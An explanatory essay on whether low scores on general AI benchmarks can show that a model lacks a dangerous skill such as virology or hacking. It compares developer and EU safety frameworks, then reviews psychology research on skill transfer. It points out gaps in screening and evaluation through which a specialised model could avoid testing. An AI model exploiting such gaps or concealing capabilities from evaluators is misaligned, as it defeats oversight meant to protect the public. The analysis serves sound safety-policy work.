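# Can General Capability Evaluations Show That an AI Model Lacks a Dangerous Specialised Skill?

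## What would it mean to certify that a dangerous skill is absent?

Developers of large language models test each new model around its release. Most of these tests measure broad abilities such as reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Fewer measure dangerous skills, meaning competence in a specific field, such as virology or software exploitation, that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Thorough tests of dangerous skills are slow and expensive, so developers and regulators sometimes treat weak results on the broad tests as a sign that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Psychologists have long studied a similar inference in people by asking how strongly general ability and specialised skill are correlated.

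Google DeepMind took a version of this shortcut in March 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast, cheap model for bulk tasks like translation. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), reports scores of 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions; 72.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code; and 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Given the GPQA score, Flash-Lite counts as weak only beside the larger models of its time. For biological weapons and other severe risks, the company relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any "critical capability level". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses that term for a level of ability at which a model would pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Because its assessments had shown Flash-Lite to be "less capable" than Pro,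 the company concluded that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach any critical level either. The card contains no results from biological-weapons tests on Flash-Lite itself.

The conclusion may well be right. Google DeepMind built Flash-Lite from Gemini 3 Pro and mentions no extra training in biology, so the model had little opportunity to pick up a skill that its stronger relatives lack. But the stated reason was overall capability, which is different from skill in virology. The card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), gives a narrower reason. It states that the model "excels at agents and coding" but shows no material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the risk domains that the company's framework covers. A comparison within the dangerous fields relies much less on general scores.

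### The bare inference and the cost of an error

In its bare form the inference runs: the model's general score lies below some cut, therefore its dangerous skill lies below some threshold. Write G for the general score, c for the cut, D for the dangerous skill, and t for the level at which that skill would materially help someone cause serious harm. Then:

G < c, therefore D < t.

Google DeepMind's argument for the first Flash-Lite compares it with Pro, a related model that has been tested, instead of using a fixed cutoff. Flash-Lite has a lower G than Pro, and Pro has D < t, so Google DeepMind concludes that Flash-Lite also has D < t. This is safer than using a fixed cutoff because someone has measured D at least once. It still assumes that the two models rank in the same order on dangerous skill as on general ability.

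In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gave the everyday version of this argument: if an AI cannot score well on a biology quiz, how could it help create a bioweapon? Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the outlet that AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Ruling out bioweapon skills requires a larger inference when the low scores are in mathematics or coding, because a biology quiz at least covers the right field.

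The two possible errors have very different consequences. A developer that wrongly suspects a harmless model pays for extra tests and perhaps for unnecessary safeguards. A false negative, in which the developer wrongly concludes that a model lacks the dangerous skill, puts other people at risk, because the developer releases the model without the measures that a correct result would have triggered, such as restricted access, monitoring for misuse and tighter security against theft. Unlike a mistake about one job applicant, this error applies to every copy of the model and every user. Anthropic, another AI developer, writes that a sufficiently advanced model could give a would-be attacker tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) and live help when an unfamiliar process goes wrong, neither of which a website can offer.

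### General tests, dangerous skills and elicitation

A general-purpose capability evaluation is a test of broad abilities, or an index built from such tests. It resembles a school-leaving examination, which covers many subjects but has no question on picking locks. Lock-picking resembles a dangerous skill because it is narrow, people can learn it without doing well at school, and burglars can use it.

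Some tests fall between these two extremes. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three biology tests that developers use. LAB-Bench draws on published information relevant to biology work in general. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, asks textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test targets the tacit knowledge that would matter in practice to someone creating an animal pathogen, and Epoch AI considers it substantially more informative about real-world risk than the other two. A low score on any of the three is more direct evidence about D than a low score in mathematics, but the three differ considerably in how direct that evidence is.

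Whether a skill would "materially help" also depends on who the user is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or enable novices. Uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it, can differ sharply between those groups. The threshold t therefore has no fixed value until someone specifies the user.

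Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance. A test with too little elicitation can underestimate what the model can do. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) mentions fine-tuning (further training on the skill in question), better prompts, several AI agents working together, and connections to whatever tools raise performance most. The company wants this effort to reflect the resources that realistic attackers would have.

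Without elicitation, a tester cannot tell a missing skill from a hidden one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", so a model can fail a test and still have the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. Absence in this strict sense is more reassuring when users can reach the model only through a company's servers and cannot retrain it, because the skill then stays absent. Users who can download the model can train it in the skill themselves.

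### Transfer, prediction and exclusion

It is easy to run together three questions about general and specialised ability.

**Transfer** concerns whether training a learner in one field improves that learner's performance in another. Near transfer is improvement on very similar tasks, as when someone who has learned to drive a car soon manages a van. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with the original one, as would happen if driving lessons made people better at chess.

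**Prediction** is about whether individuals in a population who score high on one test also tend to score high on another. The usual measure is predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts performance on something else, normally given as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means the two have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means either score fixes the other exactly. When many different tests all correlate, statisticians can often summarise them with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. For example, pupils with good marks in physics tend to have good marks in history, so one number per pupil captures much of the difference between school reports, but it is a poor description of a pupil who fails everything except music.

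**Exclusion** is a question about exceptions: does a low score on one test rule out a high score on the other?

The answers can differ. Shoe size predicts reading ability among primary-school children because both increase with age, but wearing larger shoes does not improve reading, so this is prediction without transfer. Tall people weigh more on average, but a doctor who knows only that a patient is short cannot rule out that the patient is heavy, so this is prediction without exclusion. Exclusion can also hold where prediction is poor. A person who cannot swim cannot do a lifeguard's job, but being able to swim one length is weak evidence that someone can. Swimming here is a prerequisite task, a simpler task that anything with the skill should be able to do.

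Certifying absence means concluding, with stated confidence, that a model lacks a dangerous skill even when competent users try to elicit it. To conclude this from general scores, the developer must show that low scores rule out the skill. In the notation above, the probability that D ≥ t, given G < c, must be very small for the kind of model under review. A correlation can't establish this because it averages over all models, strong and weak. It can be fairly strong even if a few models combine low general scores with high dangerous skill, and those models are the false negatives. A general factor has the same limitation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) discusses earlier work that explained models' benchmark scores through a set of latent factors, and objects that such factors support only qualitative estimates for new models or new tasks.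 This objection matters here because a model awaiting a safety decision is usually new.

Claims of absence are harder to support than claims of presence, because one clean demonstration shows that a model can do something at least some of the time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present, and notes that researchers often argue for absence from a model's failure at tasks that "supposedly require" the capability. When the failed task is a general benchmark, this argument works only if the dangerous skill really requires the ability that the benchmark measures.

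### How weak far transfer could hide a specialist

Suppose a model scores below the cutoff on a general capability test, and someone then trains it further on virology until its skill there passes the danger threshold. If that training does little to improve its other skills, its general score will stay roughly the same, so the test won't detect the change. A strong correlation between general scores and dangerous skill in earlier models offers little protection against this, because developers trained those models broadly, and the correlation reflects that practice as much as any fixed link between the skills.

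Developers build some specialised models, which are created or further trained for one field and may be more skilled in it than their general scores suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a version of the general model GPT-5.5 that received additional biology training and has greater useful biological abilities than the original. OpenAI tested it directly for dangerous biological and chemical capability, but relied on its existing assessment of GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement, a risk unrelated to the extra biology data. Reusing a related model's results in this way is more careful than comparing overall strength, because it takes into account what the extra training contained. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) likewise reports direct tests of hacking-related skills, in a coding model fine-tuned to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

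Even if far transfer is weak, a low general score could still rule out a dangerous skill, because general ability may be a prerequisite for it. Medical training does little to improve performance on school-leaving exams, yet medical schools mostly admit students who already did well on them. Specialised training of AI models could similarly leave general ability unchanged but succeed only in models that already have plenty of it. Microsoft's framework relies on a similar claim when it describes general reasoning, scientific reasoning, planning and tool use as "precursors" of the dangerous capabilities it tracks. The claim is somewhat plausible, since building a weapon takes many dependent steps, and a model that loses track of a long argument seems a poor guide through them.

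However, the user may supply whatever general ability the model lacks. A trained biologist does not need help with planning, only with the particular virology they don't know. How much general ability a dangerous skill requires of the model may therefore depend on the user. Whether specialised training raises general scores is a separate empirical question. Psychology has [decades of evidence] on that question in people, and rather less that bears on how much general ability a dangerous skill requires.

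### Screening and certifying

Screening means using a quick test to decide which models to examine more closely. At an airport, a metal detector alarm leads to a search but isn't treated as proof of a crime. Microsoft's framework uses general benchmarks for screening, as an early warning. Models that show frontier-level results then get a deeper assessment, which is meant to provide "strong confidence" about a dangerous capability. Microsoft plans to move toward more direct screening tests as these mature.

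A test can be useful for screening models but unreliable for certifying that they lack a dangerous skill. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have such a skill, and that a general test places 900 models below the cutoff, including 4 of the dangerous ones. The test directs effort well, because 6% of the 100 models sent for closer examination are dangerous, compared with 1% of the whole group. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the models below the cutoff are dangerous, but the test has still missed 40% of the models it was supposed to catch. If nobody examines those 900 further, the screen has in effect certified that they lack the skill.

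A developer can avoid this by running the specific tests even when it has no particular reason for suspicion. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model that Meta built for coding but still tested on biological and chemical knowledge and on experimental design.

Certifying that a dangerous skill is absent takes more than a test of that skill. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes an "inability argument", the claim that an AI system could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first works out how someone might cause harm with the system. It then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned on them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities,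 that later modifications will not change the result, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers. A general benchmark could be used in this argument only as a proxy task, and someone would have to show that a system that fails the benchmark would also fail at the harmful plan.

Some researchers doubt that any test can certify that a dangerous skill is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have elicited its best performance. It allows that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, not everything the system might do on its own. This leaves room for a limited certificate that specifies who tried to bring out the skill, with what tools and training, and for how long.

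A developer that cannot meet even the limited standard can instead assume that the dangerous skill is present. OpenAI did this for gpt-5-thinking. According to the *GPT-5* system card, the company treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

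## Where do AI policies rely on general scores to judge dangerous skills?

Published AI policies differ widely in how much they rely on general measures. At one extreme, a single number unrelated to biology or hacking determines which models need tests for dangerous skills. At the other, a developer tests for those skills directly, and general performance affects only how soon it runs the tests.

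Most of these policies are voluntary company documents that leave the companies considerable discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and vague commitments often made it hard to predict what a company would do. Some developers do more than their policies promise.

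### Training compute and a coding score

The coarsest measure in use is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers of models below that threshold do not have these duties unless the model qualifies on other grounds, such as a capability assessment or a decision by the European Commission.

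Training compute is a proxy for general ability, which it tends to increase, and general ability is in turn used as a proxy for dangerous skill. The amount of compute doesn't show what a model was trained on. Two models trained with 10^24 FLOP fall equally far below the compute threshold, even if much of the compute for one of them went to training on virology papers.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, were concerned instead that the threshold would cause false alarms. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers at the frontier, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and explore others based on capability. Raising the compute threshold would reduce false alarms, but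 it would also exempt more models that were trained with little compute and have a lot of specialised skill.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024; December 2025 edition) reproduces passages from twelve company policies, including one from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic promised to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models exceed 50% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Magic's list of threats includes help with biological weapons, so a coding score determines when the company must test for a biological skill. The low threshold makes the rule more cautious than it sounds, since in 2026 even Google DeepMind's cheap Flash-Lite scored well above 50%. But a model trained heavily on biology and lightly on code could stay below 50% indefinitely.

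### Microsoft's six precursor abilities

Microsoft screens with a broader set of tests. The February 2026 version of its framework names six general abilities as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Software engineering has an obvious link to hacking. Nothing on the list tests knowledge of pathogens or chemical agents.

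Microsoft has three rules for choosing the benchmarks. The best models should typically score below 70%, because a test can't show which leading model is stronger if they all score near 100%. The test must have enough prompts to average out randomness in a model's answers. And it must measure an advanced capability such as mathematical reasoning, not an "application-oriented" one such as predicting financial markets. The last rule favours broad tests over narrow ones, and would arguably exclude a test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory.

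Microsoft runs this screen on any model that falls under the main AI laws of the EU, California or New York. It screens the model during and after pre-training (the first phase of training, on general data), after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release, and repeats the screen at least every six months. A model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to elicit each dangerous skill, attack the model's safeguards and rate its risk from low to critical. Microsoft can skip this assessment for other models, which keep baseline security protection and remain under its ordinary rules for AI products.

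Microsoft uses the screen for more than early warning. Its risk models identify technical bottlenecks, the steps at which an attacker would most likely fail, and the company uses these in the screen to "rule out certain scenarios early". This is a claim, though a limited one, that the model lacks a dangerous skill. It would be sound if each bottleneck required one of the six abilities, but the framework does not present evidence that this is so.

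The trigger has no numerical value either. If "frontier" means the best models of the day, the cut c rises every few months, while the skill level t at which a model would help an attacker stays the same. A model that would have gone to deeper assessment one year could skip it the next. One defence is that an attacker gains little from a new model if others that are free to download already match it in the dangerous skill. Microsoft does weigh this kind of marginal benefit in its deeper assessments, but similar general scores don't establish that the free models match the new one in that skill.

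Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning leaves a larger gap. The company repeats the screen when it "substantially" fine-tunes a model, which it defines as using more than one third of the computation that trained the original. If it doesn't know how much computation trained another company's model, it assumes 10^25 FLOP, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25, which is also the EU's threshold for an entire model. Specialising a model can take far less computation. Microsoft also promises a new deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous skill, but only for models that have already had a deeper assessment. A model that passed the general screen and then received a modest amount of virology training would trigger neither rule, and the six-monthly repeat would use the same general tests.

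Microsoft can be stricter than this in practice. For example, it ran direct tests on the fine-tuned MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The company considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator "currently", but it plans to move to more direct screening, which would cover all the dangerous skills it tracks.

### A second trigger for specific risks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that show up in targeted safety tests. The second trigger is included because a model below the frontier on general benchmarks might still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. The proposal aims to add direct tests while keeping costs down. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but reflects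 its author's views, not the Commission's.

The same study's testing procedure undercuts this. In the first tier, every model takes a set of general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score low and raise no red flags are generally exempt from further safety testing. Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks come only in the second tier. A model with weak general scores and strong virology skills would therefore usually leave the process before anyone tested its virology, so the second trigger could not apply.

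Vanschoren makes an exception for models designed for or deployed in sensitive domains, such as medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure. This exception would cover a model sold as a virology assistant. It would be less likely to cover a general chatbot that happened to learn a lot of virology, because the chatbot's intended use wouldn't suggest a sensitive domain.

### METR's three conditions

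The evaluation non-profit METR includes more precautions in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, its template for developers whose models trail the leaders. Under this template, a developer may regard a model as safe to develop and release, with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as three conditions all hold.

The first is a general capability threshold, which requires the model to score below a set figure on every benchmark in a list. The example benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR leaves the figures blank but suggests setting them conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024. Because the figures are tied to a date, they don't rise automatically as the best models improve, though a developer could still choose to revise them.

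The second is a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on easy-to-run tests in the dangerous fields themselves. For biology, METR suggests ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols from LAB-Bench, and a similar test, BioLP-Bench. For comparison, it lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, and 38.4% for the average expert and 20% for GPT-4o on BioLP-Bench. METR says the developer should set its own limits well below the scores of both the experts and the leading models. For hacking, it mainly suggests eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in software.

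The third condition is that nobody has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences. If H is the score on the cheap hazard tests and h the limit for it, the template's inference is:

G < c, H < h, and no special training in chemistry or biology, therefore D < t.

By including the training-data condition, METR in effect concedes that a model could score low on both sets of tests and still be dangerous because of the data it was trained on. Biological design tools, which propose or analyse molecules and genetic sequences, are the clearest example. Such a model may be unable to answer a question in English, so it would score close to zero on both mathematics and ProtocolQA, whatever it could do with a genome. METR notes that these tools may need further evaluation and safeguards beyond the template.

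The condition also requires a different sort of evidence, because nobody can work out a model's training history from its test scores. It depends on the developer's records, which are good evidence for the developer but much weaker for an outsider who has to take its word. The records also become incomplete once other people can download the model and train it further. The condition covers only chemistry and biology, so a developer could train a model specially on software exploits and still meet the template's terms as long as its benchmark scores stayed low.

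A developer that meets all three conditions can skip intensive evaluations, which might include uplift experiments with non-experts on safe laboratory tasks. It is also exempt from the requirement to match any dangerous skills with safeguards and stronger security, or halt development if it cannot. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", so it asks for conservative cutoffs.

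Even the stricter part of the template allows some use of general scores. It normally requires a developer to find prerequisite tasks that the model robustly fails. But METR adds that a developer can sometimes argue that a skill is absent by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of another model that has already been through the evaluations. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument for the first Flash-Lite.

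### The EU's safe reference model

The EU's code of practice permits this kind of comparison but attaches more conditions. In an appendix, the European Commission sets out when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. Developers must make the case separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on the risk of cyberattacks but not on the risk of biological weapons.

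The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. Developers may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. They must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm, or know of any difference between the models that could be expected to make the new one more dangerous. This last requirement serves a similar purpose to METR's training-data condition and applies to every field. For example, a developer that had added a large set of exploit code to the training data would know of a relevant difference, regardless of the new model's benchmark scores.

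The developer must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail, and must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also have either gone through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The second option weakens the argument, because the comparison depends on the evidence about the reference model, and an older model's dangerous skills may never have been tested thoroughly.

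G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has a looser rule. In the passage that METR quotes, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks relevant to the hazard than another organisation's model that is "definitively below" the threshold. G42 would rarely know how a competitor trained its model, and the EU's rules would not let a developer without that knowledge use the competitor's model as a reference.

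The EU status exempts a developer from having independent outsiders evaluate the model before release, giving outside evaluators free access afterwards, updating its risk reports every six months, and publishing a summary report. The developer must still do its own evaluation of the model. The exemptions are still significant, because outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice a skill that the developer wasn't looking for.

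Another, cruder exemption frees developers from the chapter's security rules for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The clause does not mention risk-specific tests, so a developer might read it as a comparison of overall strength. On that reading, a model that is weak overall but unusually skilled in virology could go without protection against theft, even though no downloadable model matched that skill.

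### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three leading developers define their thresholds in terms of dangerous skills and test for those skills directly. General capability still influences which models they examine and when.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies least on general scores. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months that covers every publicly released model, regardless of capability. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if a new public model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't define that phrase by a score. A model that doesn't meet this condition may not be covered for some months, but a risk report must still include it.

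An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, was more permissive but still tied the comparison between models to relevant fields. As METR quotes it, a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment needed no further testing. Anthropic defined the phrase as either a large gain on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

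Google DeepMind relies more on the comparison. Under version 3.0 of its framework, which METR also quotes, the company assesses the risks of each new frontier model at its first external release. Later versions get another assessment if they show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company checks for these with capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, and can skip the new assessment if it finds neither. The quoted passage does not specify whether the increase has to be in general ability or in a dangerous field, and the company answered that question differently in the two Flash-Lite cards.

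OpenAI's main policy applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model released externally, and any update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, covers the models defined by EU and Californian law, so its scope depends partly on compute thresholds. OpenAI runs automated tests for each risk on these models. It says some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it also treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the tests include a wide safety margin.

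Strong general skills can also be a reason to suspect that a model has dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an upcoming model, Astra, showed significant advances on both coding and cybersecurity tests. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the most serious level of hacking skill. The only risk of treating a strong coding result as grounds for suspicion is unnecessary caution.

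### The practical case for general screening

Thorough testing is slow. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Its chapter lists four risks that every covered developer must assess. Testers also need subject expertise, computing time and versions of the model with few safeguards. A company can't easily repeat all of that for each small update.

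Developers also have many models to test. Microsoft says it develops and uses a wide range of models, many built for speed and low cost rather than advanced ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cites more frequent releases as a reason to develop evaluations that scale. If every small model had to be tested by a team of virologists, developers would either release far fewer models or test all of them badly. Vanschoren adds that overly broad rules would burden small companies most.

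General benchmarks can also give early warning. Developers can run them during training and fit scaling laws, which relate performance to the amount of computation used. In METR's template, developers use this method to forecast how much more training would take their models past the thresholds, which gives them time to prepare better tests and safeguards. Magic similarly promised to halt development if its models passed the coding threshold before adequate dangerous-capability evaluations were ready.

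These are good reasons to postpone expensive work such as expert red-teaming and uplift studies, but much weaker reasons to leave out cheap tests in the dangerous field. A multiple-choice biology test costs roughly as much as a multiple-choice mathematics test, and METR's template and the EU's appendix both require the two kinds of score together. Microsoft's best reply is that direct tests are still immature, and Vanschoren agrees that safety benchmarks are less developed than general ones. But an imperfect virology test can supplement a general screen, and it would catch some models that a mathematics test would miss.

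The early-warning argument also assumes that dangerous skill rises with general ability. This assumption is reasonable for a developer that makes each model larger and trains it on the same broad mix of data, but much less so for one that specialises its models.

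## Does training in one field raise people's ability in others?

If training in one field made people better at most other things, specialists would score unusually well on tests of general ability, and a low score would be some evidence that a person had no specialised training. Educators once believed something close to this, known as the doctrine of formal discipline. They thought that the mind consists of faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that exercising a faculty on one subject strengthens it for every other. Schools that followed the doctrine taught Latin and mathematics to train pupils' minds, even if the pupils would never use either subject.

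### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether improving at one task makes people better at another. They measured people's performance on one task, trained them on a second until they improved, and then measured the first again. They chose very similar tasks because everyday observation and some earlier experiments had already persuaded them that practice at noticing words, for example, would not improve mental arithmetic.

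In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye. They could look at three squares of known size but could not lay the shapes on top of them. They then made 1,000 to 2,000 practice guesses on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each one, and retook the original test.

All six people got better at guessing the areas of the training rectangles, with average errors falling by 17% to 92% between the first hundred guesses and the last hundred. They improved less consistently on the test, in which nobody told them the true areas. Five of the six improved on rectangles of the same shape as the training ones. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar sizes, four improved and two got worse, one of them making errors 75% larger than before.

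The person who improved most on the new shapes cut their average error from 28 square centimetres to about 5. They had noticed that they tended to guess too low and had started to correct for it, which helps with triangles as much as with rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two involve identical elements. An element can be a habit, such as this correction, or an idea, such as a clear memory of what 49 square centimetres looks like.

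On this theory, practice cannot strengthen a general ability to judge sizes, because no such ability exists. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that even "attention to words" was too broad to count as a single ability, since a person who attends closely to the meaning of words may overlook their spelling. In a related experiment, they had people practise going through a page and marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them on other marking tasks before and after the practice.

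The area experiment was small and had no untrained comparison group that took the test twice. People often do better at a test the second time, so the lack of such a group was more likely to exaggerate transfer than to hide it. Some other early experimenters reported wider gains, for example in memorising history after practice at memorising poetry.

A bigger weakness is that the theory provides no way to list a task's elements in advance, so whenever training carries over, a defender can find a shared element afterwards. The theory is still a useful rough guide. It implies that training in virology should help with a science test that includes biology questions, but do little for a mathematics test.

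Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured only ability. Training on one task might leave performance on a second task unchanged but make the second task quicker to learn.

### What makes transfer "far"

Later researchers disagreed about how common transfer is. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some find it very hard to demonstrate, while others see it everywhere. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame much of the confusion on comparisons between unlike cases. Two tasks can be far apart in one respect and close in another, so they propose nine dimensions of distance, three for what a person transfers and six for the setting.

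Suppose a laboratory technician changes one condition at a time and finds out why some cell cultures keep dying. Years later, the technician's home internet connection keeps failing.

| Dimension | In this example |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A general strategy, where a fixed routine such as using a pipette would be much narrower |
| Performance change | The technician might find the fault faster, find it more reliably, or just approach it differently |
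| Memory demands | High, because nobody reminds the technician to use the strategy |
| Knowledge domain | From cell biology to computer networks |
| Physical context | From a laboratory to a house |
| Temporal context | Several years later |
| Functional context | From paid work to a household chore |
| Social context | From working with colleagues to working alone |
| Modality | Little change, since both tasks are hands-on |

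If the technician fixes the connection, this is far transfer on most of the dimensions and near transfer on the last. If the technician fails, the cause could be the new subject, the lapse of time or the lack of a reminder, and an experiment that changes all three at once can't show which. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests under some of the conditions that matter most.

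When a developer uses a mathematics score to judge a model's skill in virology, the two tasks differ mostly in knowledge domain. Both usually reach the model as text, so the physical and social settings hardly change.

### A digit span of 80

The clearest example of a skill that stayed narrow comes from digit span, a memory test that measures the longest list of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing it once. Most people manage about seven, and psychologists have long treated this limit as a basic fact about short-term memory. *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* describes digit span as perhaps the most common component of intelligence tests.

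Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, report that one person raised his memory span from 7 digits to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. That person was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson's later account of the project in Nautilus, describes him as a very typical undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. *Skilled Memory*, a longer report by Chase and Ericsson (1980), describes his memory and intelligence as average for a college student.

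Faloon practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He also explained what he had been thinking after each trial.

For the first four days, Faloon did about as well as anyone else, and on the fourth he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day, his digit span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he began using ages for groups that could not be times, remembering 896 as 89.6 years, the age of a very old man. After about 100 sessions, he was coding 95% of the digit sequences in one of these ways.

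Chase and Ericsson checked his explanation by changing the lists. In one session they used only digits he could not code as running times. His average span fell by about a fifth, and the longest list he reached before his first mistake fell almost back to its starting level. He limited the drop by adapting the code, for example by remembering 564 as a converted form of 6:04. A few days later they used lists containing only running times, and his span rose by 27%.

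After Faloon had practised with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him with consonants instead. His span was about six letters, which is ordinary. They found no transfer, even though this was near transfer on eight of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions, because the task, laboratory and timing were the same and only the material differed.

Faloon took the letters test fairly early, at three months. In a 1979 conference talk, *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson put his digit span at 38 after about six months, so most of the tenfold gain was still to come when he took the test. Faloon was also only one person, but others have learned similar skills. Chase and Ericsson taught his system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was slightly ahead of where Faloon had been at that point. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes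 a separate project that trained two people with average spans on lists of 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates and concrete nouns in place of running times.

### Chunks and retrieval cues

Psychologists explain results like Faloon's through chunking, which means learning to recognise a group of items as a single familiar unit. Faloon came to store more in each item he remembered, but his short-term memory did not appear to grow. He almost always coded digits in groups of three or four, and Chase and Ericsson estimate that people can reliably hold only three or four separate items at once.

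But chunking alone can't account for 80 digits, because someone who can hold seven groups of four digits reaches 28 at most. Faloon also used what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a mental plan of numbered places that he prepared before each list began. He assigned each group of digits to a place, combined the places into larger sets, and later combined those sets into still larger ones. To recall the list, he went through the places in order. Each place reminded him of a running time, which gave him the digits.

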